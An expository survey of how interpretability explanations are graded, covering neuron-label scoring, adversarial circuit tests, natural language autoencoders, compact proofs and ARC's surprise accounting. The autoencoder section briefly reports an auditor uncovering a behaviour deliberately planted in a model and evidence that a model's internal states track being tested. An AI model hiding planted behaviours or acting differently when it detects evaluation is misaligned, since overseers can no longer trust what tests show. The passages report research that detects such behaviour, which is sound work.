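A label can get a high score even on familiar kinds of text if the sample is too small to include its mistakes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that the score came from ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five at random. They imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but the score can show this only if "2001" appears in the sample. If a share p of all texts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

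1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With one text in a thousand, that is about 0.5%, so the faulty label would almost always get away with it.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes the same weakness in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label. For a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has the reverse. Simulation scoring favours the broad label because random texts seldom contain a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature.

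Huang and colleagues therefore tested for both kinds of error in 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, then put these in sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the label. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

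The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels therefore contain information about their neurons, but they are much less reliable than a simulation score of 0.8 suggests. Labels with higher simulation scores also did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though this is weak evidence against the simulation score because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero, whereas the simulation score mostly rewards a label for predicting the strongest activations. A label could therefore be right about what activates a neuron strongly and still do badly on their test.

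*Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* describes several other scoring methods that take less compute than simulation. In "fuzzing", a language model sees a text with some tokens marked, sometimes the wrong ones, and judges whether the marks fit the label. In "generation", a model writes texts to fit the label, and the score is the number that activate the feature. Generation tests precision more directly, but the model may write only the most obvious examples. For the label "the word stop", it might write "don't stop" every time, and the score would not reflect that the feature doesn't activate on "stop" in "bus stop". Random counterexamples are also a weak test of precision, so the post discusses drawing them from texts that resemble the activating ones.

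A language model that does the scoring can make mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) used crowd workers instead, with three people judging 180 inputs for each neuron, at about $2.20 per label. The expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20–25%. That is accurate enough to compare two labelling methods over hundreds of neurons, but not to choose between two similar labels for the same neuron.

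Researchers can spoil a held-out set by using it too often. If they write 50 labels for a neuron and keep the one that best predicts the held-out activations, its score will be partly luck, and they need a fresh set of texts to find out how good the label is.

### The worst inputs of the same kind

Held-out inputs can also test a circuit, since a circuit that explains a behaviour should give the same output as the full model on any input of the relevant kind. Faithfulness scores vary widely between prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which circuits do worst.

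"Adversarial Circuit Evaluation" tested the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits by replacing all activations outside each circuit with their values on another input. For each task, it paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement inputs and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's output for all million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
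|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved romantic objects. When the sentence was about giving someone a kiss or a necklace, the circuit's output could be very different from the model's. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, though they didn't identify those parts. In seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases, the replacement input was the same Python function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word didn't appear in the prompt.

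The greater-than circuit performed best. It did worst when the prompt had a late year, such as 94, and the replacement input had an early one, such as 01. Only five two-digit endings are valid after 94, but almost any is valid after 01, so the replacement moves the output far from the right answer. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's.

The averages in the table are already poor compared with the earlier example, where a circuit that halved the probability of both names had a KL divergence of only about 0.15. One reason is that KL covers the whole vocabulary, while the original claim about the IOI circuit covered only the choice between two names. Another is that the team let the replacement input differ in its object and place as well as its names, which the original pairing did not allow. So the figures don't refute the original claim. The romantic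 objects are still a useful discovery because they give researchers somewhere specific to look for what the circuit has left out.

No sample can guarantee that it contains the worst case, but a sample can put a limit on how common bad cases are. To estimate a high percentile safely, a researcher can use a slightly higher percentile of the sample. If there are n independent samples and k is (p + ε)n, rounded up, then the chance that the k-th smallest value is at least as high as the true p-th percentile is

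P = F(k − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. The estimate is too low only if k or more of the samples fall below the true percentile, and F gives the probability that fewer do. By this formula, with 1,049 samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 99th. The guarantee covers only the distribution that the samples came from. The IOI dataset had just eight objects, so it gives no assurance about a ninth.

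### What a predictor can do without the explanation

A high rate of correct predictions may owe little to the explanation. Suppose someone predicts a network's answers correctly in 84 out of 100 cases after reading an explanation. This sounds impressive, but if the same person gets 80 right without it, the explanation has removed only a fifth of the errors:

share of errors removed = (errors without − errors with) / errors without = (20 − 16) / 20 = 20%

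A grader needs a no-explanation baseline, in which the same predictor sees the same cases and all the same information except the explanation. If the predictor gets four more answers right with the explanation, the gain could still be luck. Even if the explanation corrected four mistakes and caused none, all four changes would help one time in 16 if each were equally likely to help or hurt. If it corrected ten mistakes and caused six, the net gain would be the same but the evidence would be weaker.

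*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) included such a baseline in an experiment on people. It tested feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate one unit of a vision network as strongly as possible. Many researchers believed that these images isolate what causes the unit to respond. If so, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's response.

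Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, each with a plain square covering a different part, and chose the copy that they thought would activate the unit more. In one copy, the square covered the area where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, the area where it reduced the activation least. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Before the task, different groups saw nine feature visualisations, nine real photographs that strongly activated the unit, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or nothing.

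People who saw feature visualisations were right 68% of the time, compared with 66–67% for those who saw the other kinds of images and 60% for those who saw none. By the formula above, the feature visualisations removed a fifth of the errors, and ordinary photographs did about as well. The two lead researchers also took the test, scoring 69% with feature visualisations, 73% with photographs and 62% with no images.

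People could do this well with no information about the unit by following simple rules. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. People shown the visualisations made only about 14% fewer errors than these rules. The test may have been too crude to show the visualisations' full value, because a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part of the image that matters. But this would affect photographs as well, so it doesn't explain why the visualisations, which are supposed to be more precise, had no clear advantage over them.

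Huang and colleagues also compared neurons chosen by their labels with neurons chosen at random. A simple linear predictor trained on the activations of 16 neurons whose labels matched a concept detected the concept with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. With a single neuron, the F1 was 0.60 if the label matched and 0.29 if the neuron was random. The labels helped in finding one relevant neuron, but they added little when the predictor could combine many neurons.

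A scorer may also succeed by using clues in the test data, such as the shortcut that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found for GPT-2. Running the scorer without the label, or with another neuron's label, would show how much of the score comes from the label.

Some scores for text explanations don't test predictions. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) had a language model describe six heads from the IOI circuit and gave its descriptions a quality score of 99%, compared with 60% for fixed templates. The score is based on whether the text mentions particular heads, attention percentages and both names, so a false account of what the heads do could score 100%.

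### Inputs of a different kind

An explanation can pass all these tests on familiar kinds of input and fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers trained to predict closing brackets. The sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so a model has to keep track of which brackets are open.

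Researchers often try to understand such a model by simplifying it, for example by reducing the vectors that determine a head's attention to a few dimensions that they can plot. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified vectors back into the model and compared its predictions with the original's. With four dimensions, the two agreed almost perfectly on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. At nesting depths of 11 and 12, even a version with eight dimensions failed on strings that the original handled correctly.

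This is probably because the simplification kept only coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That was enough for the easier strings. A researcher who relied on the plot would have underestimated how well the model generalises.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. The simplified model put all of its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. It matched the original model closely on every kind of string except the more deeply nested ones, where it did slightly better. A researcher who used it as an explanation would have expected fewer mistakes on those strings than the original model makes.

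The problem also occurred in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though more deeply nested Java caused no clear drop. The gap was largest for tasks that depend on precise copying, such as repeating a variable name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. These were all small models, and the team simplified only one component at a time. An explanation of a whole circuit simplifies many components at once, so its errors could be larger.

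### Predicting a rule that the training data leaves open

Friedman and colleagues measured how existing explanations fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict models' behaviour on such inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data that two rules fit equally well. One rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the other also requires correct nesting. The training data included no strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(", which has equal numbers but closes a parenthesis before opening it.

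The team looked for heads whose attention, on strings like those used in training, distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened from all other positions. They guessed that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the rule on the new strings. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

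Those figures are less impressive when compared with a no-explanation baseline. Li and colleagues varied the models' depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that discourages large weights). They measured how well different predictors ranked held-out models using AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

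| Predictor | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |

For familiar settings, a researcher would do better to look up how a network was trained than to examine its internals. The head was useful only for new settings, where the baseline fell almost to chance. New settings are arguably the case that matters, since people seldom have hundreds of similar models to compare with the one they want to understand. But Li and colleagues needed such a population to establish that the head was a good sign.

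The more surprising result came from an ablation that made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any special attention pattern. In models with heads that consistently attended to nesting violations, the ablation made them follow the nesting rule less closely, as expected. But most of the heads that predicted the rule attended to violations only if the string ended on one. Models where heads behaved this way on the new strings followed the rule *more* closely after the ablation. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern, so these heads interfered with the rule even though they were a sign that the model had learned it.

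So the natural explanation, that the heads carry out the nesting rule, predicts well but is wrong about many of the heads. Li and colleagues accept this, but argue that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even without the mechanism, and compare their work to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. This is a reasonable defence of the prediction, but not of a mechanistic explanation based on it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn English statements into questions, another attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow (AUROC 0.76), but ablating the heads that produced this pattern changed almost nothing.

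Ablation results also failed to carry over from familiar strings to unfamiliar ones. On strings of the kind used in training, removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. A grader who ablates a part and sees no change on familiar inputs therefore can't conclude that the part does nothing on unfamiliar ones.

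### Interventions not yet tried

Simulation scoring doesn't test what a neuron does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues also tried replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones to see how the model's behaviour changed, but they mostly used correlation as a substitute that took less compute, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*.

Huang and colleagues tested the labels' causal claims with interchange interventions. They chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as converting a number of miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense, or naming a country's capital. They then swapped activations between prompts in the neurons whose labels matched the concept with the highest scores. If the labels identify the neurons the model uses, the answer should change to match the other prompt.

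On most tasks, these swaps worked about as well as swaps in random neurons, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how well their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than choosing them by label or at random. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which neurons carried the information.

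The labels were only partly responsible for the failure. The team never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer, so no label for a single neuron could have passed on its own. Neurons may be the wrong units for this kind of explanation.

### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that produces text explanations without a separate labelling step. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector from one layer and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair when the recovered vector is close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

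FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average vector and E an average over many activations. Always returning the average vector would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6–0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score measures whether a description *identifies* an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. In their example, the first part of a description links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second part is the claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score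 only to the extent that the change in wording moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether either claim was true.

An experiment by the Anthropic researchers partly supports this. They removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right content, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest. The trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't cover claims about the model's own reasoning, the ones in dispute. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, although one might expect it to fall if the reward favoured truth.

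The score's baseline, the average vector, is also weak, because any text that carries information about the input can easily beat it. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that a verbaliser could do well by quoting the input word for word. A better baseline would be the score the reconstructor gets from such a quotation, since a quotation explains nothing about the model.

The descriptions have also passed tests other than reconstruction. When a description said that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized" changed the model's choices. An AI auditor with access to the method also found the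 cause of a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model, without seeing the training data. The researchers still advise users to look for recurring themes, treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means.

Šekrst and Geld anticipate the point about edited descriptions. They reply that the edits show that a word picks out a state with some influence on the output, but not that the state has the role the description gives it. The state behind "even numbers are rewarded" could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the same edit would affect all three alike. They are right, but the "mouse" experiment doesn't need to establish the state's role. The description predicted which word the model would be steered towards, and a description of an unrelated state would not have done so. The edits are good evidence about a state's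 content and much weaker evidence about whether to call it a belief or a plan.

The distinction matters most when the claim is that a model knows it is being tested. The Anthropic researchers found that the descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the test prompts are made more realistic. The same pattern would appear if the model's internal state only tracked how artificial a prompt looks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a prompt that looks artificial but gives the model good reason to think it is in real use, or the reverse.

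Šekrst and Geld propose a less demanding check that anyone with the autoencoder could run on each claim about what a state does. The user edits the claim and reconstructs the vector again. If the vector doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support. If the vector changes, the user adds the difference to the model's activations and checks whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

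## Measuring how far the explanation compresses the behaviour

A table listing a network's output for every possible input would predict the network perfectly without compressing its behaviour at all. Compression tests therefore penalise an explanation for its length and for whatever it leaves unexplained. Researchers have measured length as the work needed to check a proof, as a number of bits, and as the computing time needed to estimate how well the network performs. Brevity is only one virtue of an explanation, but a grader can measure it without judging whether the explanation sounds convincing.

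### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

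The proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, b. The second is a mathematical argument that b can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whichever network of this design the program reads. Running the program on a particular network then proves that its accuracy is at least b. The explanation determines which calculations the program can skip. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the program has to use the worst case, as if that part had been ablated with the most harmful values, so a poor explanation gives a low b.

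The mathematical argument is short compared with even a list of the weights, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic: check simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
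| Sub-cubic, with cheaper bounds on the attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. It needs no explanation and gives the exact accuracy.

The cubic proof shows that the network must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler ones. These have the same largest and last numbers, and at most one other distinct number. For (5, 12, 40, 9), they include (5, 5, 40, 9) and (12, 12, 40, 9). The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. With some reuse of intermediate results, the proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

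The sub-cubic proofs use the rest of the explanation. The attention a number gets depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence, so the program can group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. This shortens the proof by another factor of 16, but the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

The 70.2% bound also depends on a mathematical trick. When two quantities depend on the same number in the sequence, bounding them separately means assuming the worst number for each, even if no single number is the worst for both, which loosens the bound. The trick reduces this loss by moving the part of one quantity that depends only on the shared number into the other. Without it, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9%. A low bound can therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that nobody has found the best way to use it.

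### Tighter bounds from more faithful explanations

The bound can serve as a grade only if networks that fit the explanation better get higher bounds from proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues tested this with the attention scores, which form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. If the last number made no difference, every row would be the same and a single pattern would describe the whole table. In the trained networks, the main pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varied between networks.

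The bound tended to be tighter when the ratio was higher. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound (R² = 0.41). This supports using bounds to grade explanations, but the evidence covers only one kind of inaccuracy on one task. The team also applied their proofs to 604 more models trained to find the maximum of sequences of other lengths.

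Small errors are a bigger obstacle for larger networks. If 10,000 errors are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum is usually around 100 in size, but a prover who can't rule out that they all share a sign must allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of three matrices that together produce the attention scores. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, even an excellent explanation of a network with many layers could yield no useful guarantee.

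### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work on proofs, considers guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimating a network's behaviour instead, by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship. Mathematicians reason about π the same way. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but since the digits have no known pattern, a tenth is the best guess. When ARC applied this approach to the network that finds a maximum, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds.

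Such an estimate can be wrong, and the discovery of a new pattern may change it. ARC grades the explanation behind it by asking how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The explanation uses one bit for each yes-or-no fact about the network that it relies on and that could easily have been otherwise. Anything that follows logically from those facts adds no bits.

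ARC's example is a logic circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit's output is always TRUE.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
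| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so getting TRUE for all of them has a surprise of 256 bits.

Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

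The next part of the explanation is a pattern in the NOT gates. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers either both do or neither does. Checking all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, although this tendency weakens by half with each layer if the AND and OR gates are random. By the last gate, the correlation between the two inputs is −0.125, so both are FALSE a little less often than chance, and the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. This reduces the remaining surprise by about 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 bits needed to check the pairs.

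Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs takes seven bits. It now follows logically that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

The pattern of NOT gates looked almost useless until someone noticed the pattern of ANDs and ORs. A grader who scores partial explanations by how far they compress the behaviour could therefore reject half of a very good explanation.

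ARC also has a test for when to stop looking for a better explanation. There is no reason to expect one if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour. ARC made this circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the bottom half from it, so that all 23 checks would succeed. A random circuit of the same shape would pass them all about once in eight million (2²³) tries, so the selection amounts to 23 bits, the same as the total surprise.

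### When a lookup table is good enough

A table of inputs and outputs can be the best explanation if the network has memorised its answers. Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about unrelated facts. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits, and no shorter description can reproduce them if they follow no pattern.

Now suppose the answers follow a rule that takes 20 bits to state, with 30 exceptions. Specifying which 30 of the 1,000 questions are exceptions takes about 191 bits, so the total is about 211 bits and the table is no longer good enough. ARC's criterion is that a lookup table is acceptable only if no other explanation has a lower total. It is hard to show that no such explanation exists, so in practice the criterion means that nobody has found one yet.

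### The difference from minimum description length

Surprise accounting resembles an older principle in statistics, minimum description length. A statistician choosing between models of a dataset adds the bits needed to state each model to the bits needed to record the data using that model, then picks the model with the smallest total. ARC compares its method to the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters.

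The two methods count different information. A description in the older sense must let someone who hasn't seen the data reconstruct it. In surprise accounting, the reader already has the network, and anything they can deduce from it adds no bits. The 23-bit explanation specifies only how the circuit's two halves are related. That is enough to explain why the output is always TRUE, but not to rebuild the circuit, because it doesn't specify any of the gates in the top half.

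Minimum description length can also be used to grade a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each of a network's activation vectors as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features and 20 are active at a time. Identifying the 20 active features takes about 219 bits, and recording their strengths at eight bits each takes another 160. Recording the vector's 768 coordinates directly at the same precision would take 6,144 bits. The full description length must also include the reconstruction error and the dictionary itself.

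Including the dictionary in the explanation's length matters because an autoencoder can do very well on sparsity without compressing the data. Suppose it gave each of a million activation vectors its own feature. Only one feature would be active at a time, and naming it would take just 20 bits, but the dictionary would be as long as the data.

A short description of the activations, like an accurate label for a neuron, may cover things that the rest of the network doesn't use. Surprise accounting instead starts from a behaviour and counts only what helps to explain it.

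### The 10-parameter network

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, deduced from the weights rather than from running the network on samples. Such an estimate can be very crude. If a network has to choose among ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore grades the estimates, either by surprise accounting or by how accurate they are for a given amount of computation.

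The networks ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each:

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + w x(t))

where x(t) is the number, h the hidden neurons' values, W and w weights, and ReLU a function that replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position.

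The smallest network discussed has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one, and it is wrong only about once in 13,000 tries. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. Δ should be positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₀ < x₁. ARC showed that

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, Δ has the right sign as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, because Δ changes sign there.

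| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden neurons, which leaves the network's output unchanged | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the general form of Δ | 0 |
| Check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that they agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

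The last check adds 11 bits per region because a match that close would happen by chance about once in 2¹¹ tries. The check also predicts an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Almost no surprise remains, so the total is around 40 bits.

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, since training probably had to make those pairs of coefficients almost equal. It concludes that it fully understands the network. But the match is a judgement, because nobody has counted the bits of selection in this network's training, whereas ARC knew how many choices it had made in the Boolean circuit.

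Checking the regions one by one works only because there are so few. In deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, and the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain. For the next network, which has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC considers that network more or less fully understood, though it is less confident about this one.

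### The 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, counting negative numbers as zero. Another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a running maximum, and for two of them that maximum leaves out one recent position.

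Leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position held the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten positions left out. It is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained network.

ARC does not take this as strong evidence that it had understood the trained network, though many researchers would. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't interpret, and it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the 22 in the handmade one. Its descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and it had not worked out how the errors add up. The handmade network shows one way to solve the problem, but an explanation of the trained network should also account for the 4.7% of cases the trained network gets wrong.

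ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights, with no more error than they would get by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets the challenge, though some people have made progress since. One found that the activations of four neurons closely follow a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network seems to encode its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest, and that removing almost any neuron badly hurts its accuracy. These findings come partly from observing the network as it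 runs, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce them from the weights.

### Competing with random sampling

Sampling is a demanding baseline because it works on any network, however complicated. Its average squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples. For a network that is 95.3% accurate, 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation passes if someone can use it to estimate the accuracy at least as closely in the time those 10,000 runs would take.

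ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how understanding a network could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a risk. The network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If its structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

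ARC conjectures that, for every network, some explanation would allow a mechanistic estimate to match sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation may be at most about as long as the network's weights. A first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the network's average output. ARC closed it by asking for the average in a randomly chosen context, c, so that the explanation has to be useful for many questions. The requirement is

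E_c[(G − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E_c[V(c)]

where G is the estimate, μ(c) the network's true average output in context c, V(c) the variance of its output there, and E_c an average over contexts. The estimator may use about as much time as running the network 1/ε² times, so the right-hand side is the error that sampling would have.

The estimate must also be mechanistic, which is the least precise part of the principle. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. In a mechanistic estimate, those 100 inputs would count as 1 and the rest would still average 0, unless the explanation gave a reason to think otherwise. An ARC researcher acknowledges that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and no good general way to write down a network's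 structure for an estimator to use. The researcher adds that continued failure to find good simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

### Results on wide random networks

ARC has had more success with networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It keeps track of the distribution of the activations in three steps:

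1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. At each layer, calculate how the weights and the nonlinear function change the averages, the covariances and, if there is enough computing time, the relationships among three or more neurons.
3. At the last layer, read off the average output.

These summary figures are called cumulants. For a normal distribution, every cumulant beyond the averages and covariances is zero, so the higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations differ from a normal distribution. In a wide random network the differences are small, and a few orders of cumulants are enough.

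For a network n neurons wide with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that its best method needs only n/ε² if the nonlinear function is a polynomial and the required error is small enough. The paper also reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and the more usual ReLU function. The best versions of the method beat sampling there over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

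The advantage was even greater for rare events, for which squared error can be a misleading measure. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is very accurate in absolute terms. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, sampling needs about a billion runs to have a smaller squared error than that guess. Error as a share of the true probability is a better measure. N samples provide almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in N, but with similar computation ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower to within 30%.

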